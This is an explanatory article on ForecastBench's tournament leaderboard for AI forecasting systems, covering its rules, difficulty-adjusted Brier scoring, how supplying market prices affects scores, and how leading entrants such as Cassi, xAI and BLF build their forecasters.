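# The ForecastBench tournament leaderboard for outside forecasting systems

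## What ForecastBench is and how outside teams enter

ForecastBench is a benchmark, or standard test, of how accurately AI systems predict events. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a non-profit, runs it. Every two weeks FRI publishes 500 yes-or-no questions about the future, and the systems answer with probabilities. FRI scores the answers as the outcomes become known and ranks the systems on public leaderboards alongside groups of superforecasters and members of the general public. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) defines superforecasters as highly accurate forecasters who emerged from earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

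Each system is built around a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a vast body of text to produce text. Since October 2025, outside teams have been able to enter systems on one of the rankings, the tournament leaderboard, and to add web search, extra training or any other aid to the model. The Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 post, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, is based mainly on that ranking.

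### Why the questions lie in the future

If a test asks an LLM about an election held before the cutoff date of its training text, the result may be in that text, and a good score would then measure memory. Asking only about events after the cutoff does not fully solve the problem for a system that searches the web, because a search can return a page edited after the event. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, call this temporal leakage and argue that its many forms make evaluation results hard to trust, including some claims that LLMs match human forecasters.

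Testing a forecasting system on past questions takes effort because the tester has to keep out information from after the forecast date. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) ran his own system on 400 old ForecastBench questions. He filtered its searches by date, had an LLM screen the results for leaks, cut off the data tools at the forecast date and blocked the web addresses that hold the answers. A second model audited the search results that got through and still flagged later information in 1.5% of them.

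FRI avoids the problem by asking only about events whose outcomes are not yet settled and by refusing to backfill forecasts for earlier rounds, so no training text can contain the answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the scores, therefore sees no risk of contamination from training.

The protection covers the answers but not the style of question. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, argues in its April 2026 critique *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that developers now know how FRI generates many of its questions and which data settle them, and can prepare for them. A system that has practised on the format still has to predict the future, but its score may overstate how well it would do on unfamiliar questions. Using future events also means that FRI has to wait for them before it can score anything, and nobody can rerun a round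 under its original conditions.

### From the 2024 launch to the 2025 relaunch

FRI launched the benchmark in 2024. Karger, Bastani and colleagues presented it in *ForecastBench* (2025), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR. The team came from FRI, New York University, Berkeley, the University of Pennsylvania and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. It included Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research on forecasting tournaments led to the term superforecaster. The original question sets had 1,000 questions from nine sources. On a random subset of 200 questions, superforecasters beat the best LLM.

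Raw scores stopped being comparable because new models answered different questions from those the humans and older models had answered. FRI also ran its models on basic prompts without access to news, which probably understated what LLMs could do. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) announced a relaunch to address both problems. FRI now adjusted scores for question difficulty, ranked plain and enhanced models separately, and invited outside teams to join the enhanced ranking. xAI, Cassi, Lightning Rod and Mantic were among those that responded, according to *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds).

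### Dataset questions, market questions and the freeze value

Half the questions in each round are dataset questions, which FRI's software generates from templates and data series. The series come from ACLED (counts of political violence and protest), DBnomics and FRED (collections of economic statistics), Yahoo! Finance and Wikipedia. One question in the round of 28 September 2025 asked whether the Cleveland Fed's measure of 30-year expected inflation would be higher on 28 September 2026 than on the day of the forecast.

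Murphy writes the general form of a dataset question as P(Y(r) > v | data up to d). On date d, a forecaster estimates the probability that the series Y will exceed a reference value v on a later date r. A question can cover up to eight such dates, each requiring its own probability. The benchmark's horizons range from a week to ten years.

The other half consists of market questions, which FRI takes from four forecasting platforms: Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Users of these sites trade on an event or post their own probabilities, and the site turns this activity into one current figure, loosely called the market price. A Metaculus question in the same September round asked whether the Centers for Disease Control would report at least 10,000 US cases of H5 bird flu before 1 January 2026. Teams submit a single forecast for each market question.

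The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) gives dataset and market questions equal weight in the overall score, although they may test different skills. Dataset questions reward looking up figures and working out how often something has happened before, which suits LLMs. Market questions more often depend on a novel event, and FRI considers them in some ways the better test of human-like forecasting. However, Good Judgment points out that some market questions, such as those on commodity prices or casualty counts, are effectively dataset questions.

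Every market question comes with a freeze value, which is the platform's probability on the day FRI built the question set, ten days before forecasts are due. In *The Copier Line*, an outside analysis of FRI's public code and data, Dominus (2026) compared FRI's runs of its baseline models on identical questions with and without the freeze value. Scores improved with the freeze value in 29 of 30 runs, and the median gain across all 30 was 15.66 points on the Brier Index, a scale from 0 to 100 on which answering 50% every time earns 50.

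The hint is also ten days old when forecasts are due. A system with web access can look up the current price instead, and Bastani and colleagues noted at the relaunch that this would beat copying the hint FRI supplies.

### The three leaderboards

| Leaderboard | Who is on it | Questions scored | When a new entry appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | LLMs that FRI runs without tools, extra training or freeze values | Dataset and market | After 50 days |
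| Tournament | Outside entries, and LLMs that FRI runs with freeze values | Dataset and market | After 50 days |
| Preliminary | Recent entries | Dataset only | Once 225 dataset questions have resolved |

FRI holds the prompt constant on the baseline leaderboard so that a better score should come from a better model. The tournament leaderboard is for the best accuracy anyone can get out of an LLM by any means. FRI updates the standings nightly as questions resolve, so a rank is hard to interpret without its date.

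FRI told Dominus that it plans to retire the baseline leaderboard. A ranking without freeze values was still online when Dominus published this on 21 August 2026, and it is unconfirmed whether FRI has since withdrawn it. Dominus gives no reason for the plan. A possible reason is in the relaunch post, where Bastani and colleagues warned that more capable models might search for relevant prediction markets without prompting, which would make the baseline and tournament rankings less distinct.

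The preliminary leaderboard, which Good Judgment describes as a staging area, was in use by March 2026. It has no market score or overall score, so anyone who cites a high place on it as proof that an AI has overtaken superforecasters is relying only on the half of the benchmark that suits AI best.

### One entry's path through a round

*Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds), written before the round of 9 November 2025, explains how outside teams enter.

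A team first emails FRI the addresses of the people who will upload its forecasts. FRI opens a secure folder for the team on Google's cloud service and confirms the next due date. The team then writes a program that reads the question file, prompts the model with whatever information the team chooses and writes out the probabilities. The team can test the program on an earlier question set.

FRI drew the November questions from its question bank on 30 October. It published the file of 250 market and 250 dataset questions at 00:00 UTC on 9 November, and teams had until 23:59:59 UTC that day to upload their answers. A complete submission can contain up to 2,250 probabilities, with one for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question. Because the window is short, all entrants work from much the same news. The next round followed two weeks later.

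FRI releases the forecasts for anyone to download one day after the deadline. Outsiders have used them. Murphy compared his system with leading entries on the rounds of 26 October and 9 November 2025, and Dominus analyzed 423,396 resolved market forecasts.

In the 2025 guide, Bastani and colleagues said the first questions would resolve 14 days after submission, which is 23 November for an entry submitted on 9 November. This seems to have changed, since by July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute was reporting that an entry typically has its 225 resolved dataset questions, and so its preliminary rank, after about ten days. That fits a shortest horizon of one week plus a few days for data to arrive. The entry gets its tournament rank 50 days after submission, on 29 December.

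### What the rules allow

Under the autumn 2025 guide, teams may enter any method based on an LLM, including a fine-tuned model (one trained further on chosen examples) or a custom scaffold (a program that runs the model's searches, prompts and intermediate steps). Teams may keep their code private. If they share it, FRI features it on its wiki.

Teams may also stay anonymous. As of July 2026, the tournament page hid these teams unless the reader switched on "show anonymous teams". Dominus lists several under pseudonyms such as red-lizard and blue-turtle.

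Dominus reported in August 2026 that an entry needs forecasts for at least 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard, and that FRI fills in any missing forecast at 50%. Without the 95% minimum, the filled-in forecasts could outweigh the real ones. Murphy had this problem in his own experiments, where he also counted a failed run as 50%. One model submitted forecasts on only 6.2% of market questions in one configuration and on 82.4% in another. He left the comparison out of his results because it reflected how often the model produced a forecast as well as how good its forecasts were.

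FRI's submission guide and its later posts don't cap entries per team or ban people from adjusting the forecasts. It is unconfirmed whether the detailed instructions on FRI's wiki add either limit. Teams commonly submit multiple entries, and one company, Torchcast, held the top three places on the preliminary leaderboard in July 2026. A team with several entries has several chances of a lucky score, which matters when interpreting the ranks. One day is little time for a person to review 500 questions, but it is enough to adjust some of the forecasts.

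ForecastBench's rules are less strict than those of Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* (2026), a tournament for forecasting bots with a $58,000 prize pool. Metaculus' basic rules require "no human in the loop" and allow only one prize-eligible bot per user. Bot makers must also be willing to share their code or a description of how the bot works.

### Why FRI waits 50 days

A ranking based on a few dozen outcomes depends a lot on luck. At the October 2025 relaunch, FRI began keeping new models off the leaderboard for 50 days, because its analysis showed that a reliable estimate requires about that much forecasting history. The first well-known model affected was OpenAI's GPT-5, which entered on 31 August 2025 and was due to appear on the leaderboard on 20 October. The rule still applied in July 2026.

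FRI analysed how well early rankings hold up as more questions resolve. For market questions, Dominus reports, the agreement levels off at around 0.8 to 0.9, presumably on a correlation scale where 1 would mean an unchanged order. The argument for stopping at 50 days is that waiting longer would add little once agreement has levelled off. But only about 70% of the entries in the top quarter at 50 days stay there.

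Market questions resolve slowly. Of the 90 that superforecasters answered in July 2024, only 57 had resolved by August 2026. Dataset questions provide evidence sooner. By day 50, the 7-day and 30-day outcomes of a team's first round are known, but the 90-day outcomes are not. A team that submits every fortnight will also have entered three more rounds by then.

Good Judgment and the Forecasting Research Institute disagree about how much to trust the preliminary ranking in the meantime. In April 2026 Good Judgment dismissed early claims of parity with superforecasters as noise in a small sample, noting that four Google DeepMind entries had been above the superforecaster median in March and three of them had fallen below it by mid-April. In July the Forecasting Research Institute described the early results as robust, citing its stability analysis. Both can be right. News coverage focuses on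 whether entries pass the superforecasters, and entries with scores close to theirs can move above or below them while the overall ranking hardly changes.

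## How the leaderboard turns forecasts into scores

ForecastBench's rankings start from the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

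The Brier score is strictly proper, as Karger and colleagues note, which means forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they believe. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% gets the lowest, and therefore best, average score of 0.21. A forecast of 100% averages 0.30, and a forecast of 50% averages 0.25.

### Why raw scores mislead

A plain average of scores is a fair comparison only when everyone answers the same questions, and ForecastBench's entrants do not. Almost anyone can score close to zero on whether a very unlikely event will happen next week, while even an excellent forecaster will average nearly 0.25 on questions that are close to coin flips. In Murphy's experiments, differences in question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variance in performance.

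One remedy is to compare two systems only on the questions both answered, as Murphy did. That is impossible for many of the comparisons people care about most. For example, the superforecasters share no questions with GPT-4.5, the OpenAI model that led the LLMs when FRI relaunched the benchmark, because they gave their forecasts in July 2024 and GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025.

### The difficulty adjustment

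FRI instead estimates how hard each question was and corrects for it. Murphy gives the formula, citing FRI's methodology report, *ForecastBench: Updated Ranking Methodology* (2025):

adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

Subtracting the difficulty reduces the penalty for a large error on a hard question. Adding the average back keeps the scores on the familiar scale, where always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

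For dataset questions, FRI works out the difficulty from the forecasters' own results, using a two-way fixed effects model. The model treats each Brier score as the sum of the forecaster's general level of error, the question's difficulty and an unexplained remainder, and finds the values that best fit all the results together. Here is an invented example with two forecasters and three questions:

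| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Raw average | Adjusted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0.10 | 0.30 | no answer | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Forecaster B | no answer | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Estimated difficulty | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.30 | | |

A has the better raw average, but B is ahead after the adjustment. B did better by 0.10 on the one question they share, so under the model, A's errors are generally 0.10 larger than B's and question 1 was very easy.

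With hundreds of entries, even those that share no questions are connected through chains of forecasters whose questions overlap. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.5's standing relative to the superforecasters is extrapolated entirely through intermediate models, and that confidence in a ranking falls as the overlap shrinks. Dominus reports that FRI also drops models from the estimation once they are more than a year past their training cutoff. This presumably keeps an ageing model's growing errors from making new questions look harder than they are.

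For market questions on the tournament leaderboard, the difficulty is the squared error of the platform's probability on the day forecasts are due. If that probability was 30% and the event happened, the difficulty is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. A forecaster who said 40% has a Brier score of 0.36, which is 0.13 better than the market's. FRI reasons that forecasters should rank above the market only if they outperform it.

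Dominus found the same rule in FRI's public code and compared question difficulties over five consecutive days in August 2026. The difficulties of all 2,987 market questions stayed the same on the tournament leaderboard, since a resolved question's price and outcome are fixed. They all changed on the baseline leaderboard, where FRI estimates the difficulty of market questions from forecasters' results too. FRI told Dominus that the due-date price is the right reference for tournament entries because they have tools and scaffolding.

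FRI tested the adjustment in a simulation by comparing the rankings from four scoring methods with the forecasters' true skill. According to Dominus's account of the methodology report, the difficulty-adjusted score had a rank correlation with true skill of 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect ordering, and the plain Brier score had 0.64. Metaculus' Peer Score, which compares forecasters with others on the same question, had 0.81, and a version of the Brier Skill Score, which measures improvement over a reference forecast, had 0.78.

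A simulation can't establish that real questions behave as the adjustment assumes. Subtracting the market's error is neutral only if a forecaster's margin over the market is the same on easy and hard questions. Dominus found that the margin varies. When the market's squared error rises by 0.1, the average entry's rises by only about 0.067, so an entry that happens to face more uncertain questions gets a somewhat better score than it should. Correcting for this only moves the superforecasters' adjusted market score from −0.0173 to −0.0179, because their mix of questions gave them almost no advantage or disadvantage.

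### The Brier Index and the overall score

In March 2026 FRI began publishing its scores as a Brier Index, which Kučinskas and colleagues define as (1 − √Brier score) × 100. Perfect foresight earns 100, always answering 50% earns 50, and being certain and wrong every time earns 0. A forecaster who gave 70% to every event that happened and 30% to every event that didn't would have a Brier score of 0.09 and an index of 70.

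The index is not the percentage of questions a forecaster got right. A forecaster who gives a 51% probability to every event that happens and 49% to every event that doesn't is on the right side of 50% every time but has an index of only 51.

Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that the index was strictly proper, like the Brier score, but withdrew the claim on 5 March after readers pointed out the error. On a single question, a forecaster who believes the probability is 70% would maximise the expected index by answering 100%. This incentive to exaggerate shrinks quickly as questions are added. With ten independent questions, the best answer is very close to the forecaster's true belief, and FRI averages over hundreds of questions before taking the square root.

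FRI also averages the Brier scores for dataset and market questions before taking the square root. On the leaderboard of 20 April 2026, which Murphy reproduces, the superforecaster median had indexes of 63.9 on dataset questions, 80.3 on market questions and 70.9 overall. The first two indexes correspond to Brier scores of 0.1303 and 0.0388, whose average of 0.0846 converts to the published overall index. Averaging the indexes themselves would give 72.1. Murphy uses that method in his own tables, so his overall figures are higher than FRI's method would give.

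The leaderboard weights the market and dataset scores equally, so a single question counts for more in the set with fewer questions. In August 2026 the superforecasters had 57 resolved market questions and 521 resolved dataset questions, so each market question counted about nine times as much as each dataset question.

### Why the superforecasters' index fell

On those 57 market questions, the superforecaster median had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the due-date prices had 0.1003. The difference of −0.0173 is the superforecasters' adjusted market score before FRI adds back the average difficulty, which Dominus calls the anchor. On 11 August 2026 the anchor was 0.076935, so the calculation was:

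−0.0173 + 0.076935 = 0.059635

(1 − √0.059635) × 100 = 75.6

In April the superforecasters' same, unchanged forecasts had scored 80.3. Their adjusted score was still about −0.0173, having shifted only marginally when one more question resolved in July. But the anchor had risen by 36.9%, from about 0.056, because the pool of resolved market questions had become harder on average.

A higher anchor lowers every entry's market index and narrows the gaps between entries, but leaves their order unchanged. The superforecasters had the same adjusted score on 9 April and 10 August, but their index was 3.99 points above that of the due-date price on the first date and 3.34 points above it on the second.

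Comparing indexes from different dates can therefore give the wrong ranking. In April, Good Judgment correctly reported an index of 80.3 for the superforecasters on market questions and 75.8 for the nearest AI. In August, an entry from the company Cassi had 76.6. That looks worse than the superforecasters' April index, but it was better than their August index of 75.6. Cassi's adjusted score of −0.0220 put it ahead. Dominus recommends quoting adjusted scores for this reason.

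### The copier line

FRI subtracts the market's error, so a market score on the tournament leaderboard measures how much a forecaster improves on the due-date price. An entry that submitted this price unchanged would have an adjusted score of zero and, with the August anchor, an index of (1 − √0.076935) × 100 = 72.26.

The freeze value that FRI supplies is ten days older than the due-date price and slightly less accurate. Across 3,175 resolved questions for which Dominus had both prices, the due-date price had a Brier score of 0.076674 and the freeze value had 0.084268. Adding the difference of 0.007594 to the anchor gives 0.084529, which corresponds to an index of 70.93. Dominus calls such scores copier lines because an entrant can earn them by copying the price.

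| August 2026 | Adjusted market score | Market index |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi-2026-05-10 | −0.0220 | 76.6 |
| Superforecaster median | −0.0173 | 75.6 |
| Due-date price, unchanged | 0 | 72.26 |
| Freeze value, unchanged | +0.0076 | 70.93 |

Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored 70.93 or lower and 239 scored 72.26 or lower. Both lines rest on the assumption that the copier gets a representative sample of the questions, and both change when the anchor changes. The due-date line was 76.31 in April.

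Dominus treats 70.93 as the real baseline, arguing that no participant could have copied the due-date price because none of them saw it. This holds for a model that gets only FRI's prompt, but it is less convincing for outside systems that look up the current price, which should be very close to the one FRI uses for scoring. For those systems, 72.26 is the more appropriate baseline, and Cassi's lead over copying the price falls from 5.67 points to about 4.3.

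### Testing 527 entries against the market

A score above the line could still be luck, so Dominus took the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions and resampled each one's questions 2,000 times to see how much its adjusted score varied. With so many tests, some entries will seem to beat the market by chance. Dominus used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5%. After this correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

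Dominus says the 442 scored worse than the price they were given (the freeze value), but the adjusted score compares them with the more recent due-date price. Some of them may have lost only because their information was ten days old. Failing to beat the due-date price doesn't rule out an improvement on the freeze value.

Cassi and the superforecaster median came closest to beating the market. Without the correction, both were significantly better than the market (p-values of 0.004 and 0.017), but Dominus calculates that chance alone would produce about two such results. Dominus still considers the uncorrected figures worth reporting because FRI and Good Judgment had singled out these two entries before the analysis. This argument is stronger for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human reference since 2024. FRI singled out Cassi because it was at the top of this leaderboard,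 which was based on largely the same resolved questions, so the test was hardly independent of the result that prompted it.

These tests differ from FRI's own parity tests, which compare AI systems with superforecasters. An AI can match the superforecasters even if neither has been shown to beat the market.

Murphy's much smaller comparison had a similar result. On 200 market questions from autumn 2025, his system's index was 2.3 points higher than the market price's, but the difference was not significant. xAI's Grok 4.20 and Lightning Rod's Foresight-32B each answered half of those questions and scored slightly below the market price.

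### What supplying the freeze value does

Dominus's comparison of FRI's baseline models with and without the freeze value (the market price) is the cleanest evidence of how much the price helps, because the same model answers each question twice and the question's difficulty cancels out. Across 2,916 matched pairs, the models' median market index was 51.5 without the freeze value, barely better than always answering 50%. With it, the median was 68.1, still below the 70.93 they would have scored by submitting the freeze value unchanged.

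*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the forecasting-system developer Vaticinus Research, examines 46 matched pairs of model configurations from the July 2024 round. Giving models the market price improved the Brier score in all 17 model families and moved every family's forecasts closer to that price. The median improvement was 0.033, while Dominus's figures imply an improvement of about 0.13. The two analyses cover different runs, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

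More capable models don't necessarily improve more on the market's price. In the experiments for *Do Your Own Research* (2026), a paper on training LLMs to search before they forecast, every model that could see the price converged on the crowd's forecast without reliably beating it. These models included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and a far smaller model with no forecasting training. The paper concluded that comparing models that can see the price measures price-copying, and its main evaluation hid the price.

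### The copying objection

FRI itself raised the problem at the October 2025 relaunch. GPT-4.5 was then the best LLM on market questions, ahead of several newer models. Bastani and colleagues found that its forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. It gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median deviation from the price was half a percentage point. They called this a shortcut that reveals little about a model's underlying abilities.

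In July 2026, Good Judgment complained in *Not So Fast* that FRI's announcement of parity had left this finding out. It argued that nobody had explored whether the top systems forecast independently or aggregate market prices "with extra steps". Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is fair. Murphy reports that Cassi, Grok 4.20 and Foresight-32B all have the crowd's estimate in their prompts for market questions.

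Dominus's analysis, published a month later, partly answers this question. Of 531 sets of forecasts, 77 correlated with the market price at above 0.95, including nine at above 0.99. Among the top 30 entries, the anonymous red-lizard was within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of its forecasts, and blue-turtle on 58%. Copying alone would not explain Cassi's position, though, because a system that only returned the market price would probably score several points lower.

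A system whose forecast is close to the market price may have copied the freeze value, looked up a live price, or studied the evidence and found no reason to disagree with the market. Outside teams don't publish their prompts, so readers can't tell which from the forecasts alone. About half the market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, where two forecasters working independently would often give nearly the same answer. The superforecasters also had the freeze value, and one of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

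Vaticinus Research tried to avoid this problem by measuring how much information a forecast adds to the price. It fitted a statistical model that predicts outcomes from the price alone, then added the LLM's forecast and checked how much the predictions improved. Across 25 rounds from July 2024 to May 2026, forecasts from FRI's own LLM runs added about 0.001 nats each (a nat is a unit of information), which is close to nothing. The superforecasters added about 0.09 in their only round. Outside teams' systems averaged 0.004, but most of their advantage disappears when their best round is excluded. The measure is also too noisy to use on single entries, so it can't show whether Cassi's forecasts add information to the market price.

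## The leading entrants and how their systems work

Teams may keep their code private, so most public descriptions of the leading systems come from the teams themselves. FRI asked xAI and Cassi, its two best outside entrants from autumn 2025, how they had made their forecasts. Bastani and colleagues published the answers in January 2026. The two teams had tied on the leaderboard with very different systems.

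### xAI and Cassi

xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, did little more than run its model several times. It gave an early preview of Grok 4.20 the question and the standard Grok tools, which are web search, a search of the social network X and a Python interpreter for calculations. The model made eight forecasts for each question and xAI submitted the average. Averaging helps because one run may find an article that another misses, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel out.

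Cassi's system generates sub-questions and search queries, retrieves current articles through the search service Tavily, and discards any that are irrelevant or out of date. In the run Cassi described, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 then made forecasts, and another LLM analysed their reasoning and wrote the final forecast. Cassi does not statistically correct that forecast for over- or underconfidence, because it found that current LLMs' probabilities are already broadly accurate.

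Market questions go through one more step, crowd adjustment. The system compares its forecast with the market price, and if the two differ significantly, an LLM reviews the forecast and may change it. For example, if the models forecast 70% and the market price is 40%, the reviewing LLM might lower the forecast to 45% after finding that the models misread the deadline, or keep it at 70% if their evidence is convincing. FRI's account doesn't specify how large the difference must be to trigger a review.

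Cassi entered the system with and without crowd adjustment, and the adjusted version scored nearly 0.01 Brier points better. That is a large gain, as superforecasters led the best LLMs by 0.017 at the time. If the figure refers to the overall score, the gain on market questions alone was nearly 0.02, since they make up half of that score. Some of the gain probably came from the information in the market price rather than better reasoning, because moving an outlying forecast towards the price helps any forecaster who is less accurate than the market.

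According to the Forecasting Research Institute, by July 2026 Cassi had kept its overall architecture but changed how the system gathers, organises and synthesises information, and integrated relevant data sources better. It is unclear whether o3 and GPT-5 still make the forecasts.

### Small models trained to forecast

Lightning Rod instead specialises the model itself. Its Foresight-32B, which has 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), entered the round of 9 November 2025. Murphy lists it among the systems that use search and tools. Lightning Rod (2026) describes the successor, Foresight-v3, as the only model at its level on the leaderboard that runs on a single GPU (the type of chip used for AI), can be trained further for a particular field and can run in a customer's own cloud. The company had submitted a fourth version by July 2026. It doesn't explain in its announcement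 how it trained either version.

Reinforcement learning on outcomes, a common way to train forecasting models, gives a model a higher reward when its forecasts turn out to be accurate. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) argue that this feedback is slow, and that it is noisy because a badly reasoned guess can be right. They checked 150 runs by leading LLMs on 30 Polymarket questions for errors such as overstated evidence. Runs with errors predicted the correct outcome about as often as runs without them.

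DeepForecaster is the newest published method with ForecastBench results. It is based on Qwen3.6, an open model with 35 billion parameters. Most search-based forecasters keep every search result and reasoning step in one growing text, which fills up with old and duplicated material. DeepForecaster can instead "fold" its work whenever it finishes a line of inquiry. It writes down its current probabilities, the evidence, a search history and what it still needs to look up, then deletes the raw material and continues from these notes.

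Folding also divides a run into segments that can be graded separately. Another LLM, GLM-5.2, scores each segment on its searches, use of evidence, inferences, probabilities and notes. A segment with a serious fault, such as a made-up fact, gets a reward of −1 regardless of its other qualities. The grader never sees the outcome, so training doesn't have to wait for questions to resolve.

The better of two DeepForecaster versions had a Brier score of 0.151 on 229 ForecastBench questions that had resolved by 16 September 2026. Using ordinary search tools, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 0.175 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.184. How much folding contributed is less clear. The two DeepForecaster versions were trained with different reinforcement learning algorithms. Models trained with one algorithm scored 0.197 without folding and 0.151 with it, while those trained with the other scored 0.179 and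 0.176. The models that used folding also had an extra round of training on example runs, and some of the difference may be chance, given only 229 questions.

### Companies that disclose little

Torchcast told the Forecasting Research Institute that its system uses several agents (LLMs that plan and carry out steps on their own) to analyse each question, gather evidence and generate different perspectives before it produces a final probability. The system uses both commercial LLMs and models that Torchcast trained itself. The company's short description of this proprietary system omits how many agents it uses and how it combines their views into one probability.

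FRI names Mantic as an entrant but does not describe its method. Murphy cites 2026 work by Mantic on training LLMs to predict world events, but whether Mantic's ForecastBench entries use those models is unconfirmed. FRI also does not describe the method behind green-tree, the Google DeepMind entry that was for a time the only one above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard.

FutureSearch keeps its agent's internals private but has explained how it improves the agent. The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an edited interview with chief executive Dan Schwarz, describes the company's forecasts as multi-agent. Alexander (2026) tried the product and, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, compares such systems to an ordinary AI assistant that is slower and more expensive because it does more work.

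Developers must wait months for a live tournament to show whether a change to a prompt helped, and by then the questions, the news and the competing systems have all changed. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) describes the company's alternative, a set of 1,907 questions that have already resolved. Each question comes with tens of thousands of web pages saved before the outcome was known. The agent starts at a simulated date, can search only the saved pages from before that date, and gets its score immediately. A full test takes hours and costs about $2,000, or about $1 per forecast.

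On these questions, FutureSearch's agent beat the best single model in its comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort, by 0.010 (margin of error about 0.003). The score combines the Brier score with a similar measure for numeric forecasts. FutureSearch left out the newest models at maximum effort because fully testing one would have cost over $6,000. Epoch AI republishes FutureSearch's results, so its figures are not an independent check.

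FutureSearch also ran the same models with the same prompts in its own scaffold and in the model developers' scaffolds. GPT-5.5 scored 0.009 better in OpenAI's scaffold but cost about four times as much. Claude Opus 4.8's scores did not differ significantly between the two scaffolds at high effort and were slightly worse in Anthropic's scaffold at maximum effort.

### BLF and its running belief state

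Murphy tested the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster (BLF) on 400 past ForecastBench questions. BLF starts with the question and either the market price or, for a dataset question, how often similar questions have resolved yes. An LLM then takes up to ten steps. In each step, it chooses an action, such as searching the web, opening a page or downloading a data series, and updates a short "belief state". The belief state contains a probability, a confidence level, the main evidence on each side and the questions still open. BLF runs this process five times and combines the probabilities.

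One of Murphy's examples is a Metaculus tournament question about whether WorldAtlas.com would display the name "Gulf of America" before 1 July 2025. In one run, BLF started at 50% and fell to 5% after a search suggested that attempts to rename places usually fail. It rose to 65% after finding President Trump's executive order and a change by Google Maps. After several inconclusive searches, it reasoned that WorldAtlas used static map images, which take years to update, and submitted 28%. The other four runs missed this point, and the average of all five was 57%. The answer was no, so the average was less accurate than the best run, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be.

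The name refers to Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, but in BLF the LLM writes a new probability without calculating it from the formula. Murphy also tried using the formula, with an LLM rating how typical each search result would be if the answer were yes and if it were no. On 80 questions, the best version of this had a Brier Index of 65.7, compared with 70.4 for the LLM's own updates.

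The next table gives BLF's lead in Brier Index points over three leaderboard entrants, using only questions that both systems answered. The last row is a baseline that uses no LLM and submits the market price or the historical frequency. Asterisks mark differences significant at the 5% level.

| BLF compared with | Market | Dataset | Overall | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi | +1.7 | +3.1* | +2.4* | 26 October and 9 November 2025 |
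| Grok 4.20 | +1.9 | +1.0 | +1.4 | 26 October 2025 |
| Foresight-32B | +5.7* | +5.5* | +5.6* | 9 November 2025 |
| Price or historical frequency | +2.3 | +4.5* | +3.4* | 26 October and 9 November 2025 |

Of the four systems, only BLF beat the simple baseline significantly overall. But it ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released after both rounds, so its rivals could not have used that model.

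Murphy's ablations, which remove one part of the system at a time, show more clearly what the design adds. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the belief state raised the overall index by 3.0 points, mostly through market questions. Without it, the same model and tools had an index of 70.2, close to Cassi's 70.8. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash gained 2.0 points from the belief state, but GPT-5.4 did slightly worse with it, though the difference could be chance. Murphy doesn't know why, but he found that using the belief state made the five runs agree with each other more closely on both Gemini models and slightly less closely on GPT-5.4.

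He also tested a version that keeps only the belief state and the latest result, much as DeepForecaster does after a fold. It scored 2.4 points higher than the version with the full history, but the difference, measured on 92 questions, was not significant.

### The AIA Forecaster and disagreements over method

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie et al., 2025) describes a system built at Bridgewater AIA Labs, part of the investment firm Bridgewater. Several agents research a question independently, each choosing its next search based on what it has already found, and each gives a probability. A supervisor agent reads their reasoning, looks for disagreements and runs further searches to settle them. The system then applies Platt scaling, a statistical correction that here moves probabilities away from 50%.

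The team added the correction because it found that LLMs hedge. They might forecast 60% for an event with a true probability of 85%. Cassi reported no need for such a correction. Murphy found no significant overall gain from one with Gemini 3.1 Pro, although he saw small gains in preliminary tests with an older Kimi model. Whether a correction helps may depend on the model, and one fitted to one model's hedging could make another overconfident.

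The evidence on supervisors is also mixed. When Alur and colleagues asked an LLM to read all the forecasts and choose a final number, it did worse than a plain average because it gave too much weight to outliers. Asking it to research the disagreements between forecasts solved the problem in their tests. Murphy tried a similar method on ForecastBench questions, with a final LLM that could run its own searches, but it did worse than averaging. xAI's simple average of eight forecasts therefore looks like a reasonable choice.

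### Tests on past questions and live entries

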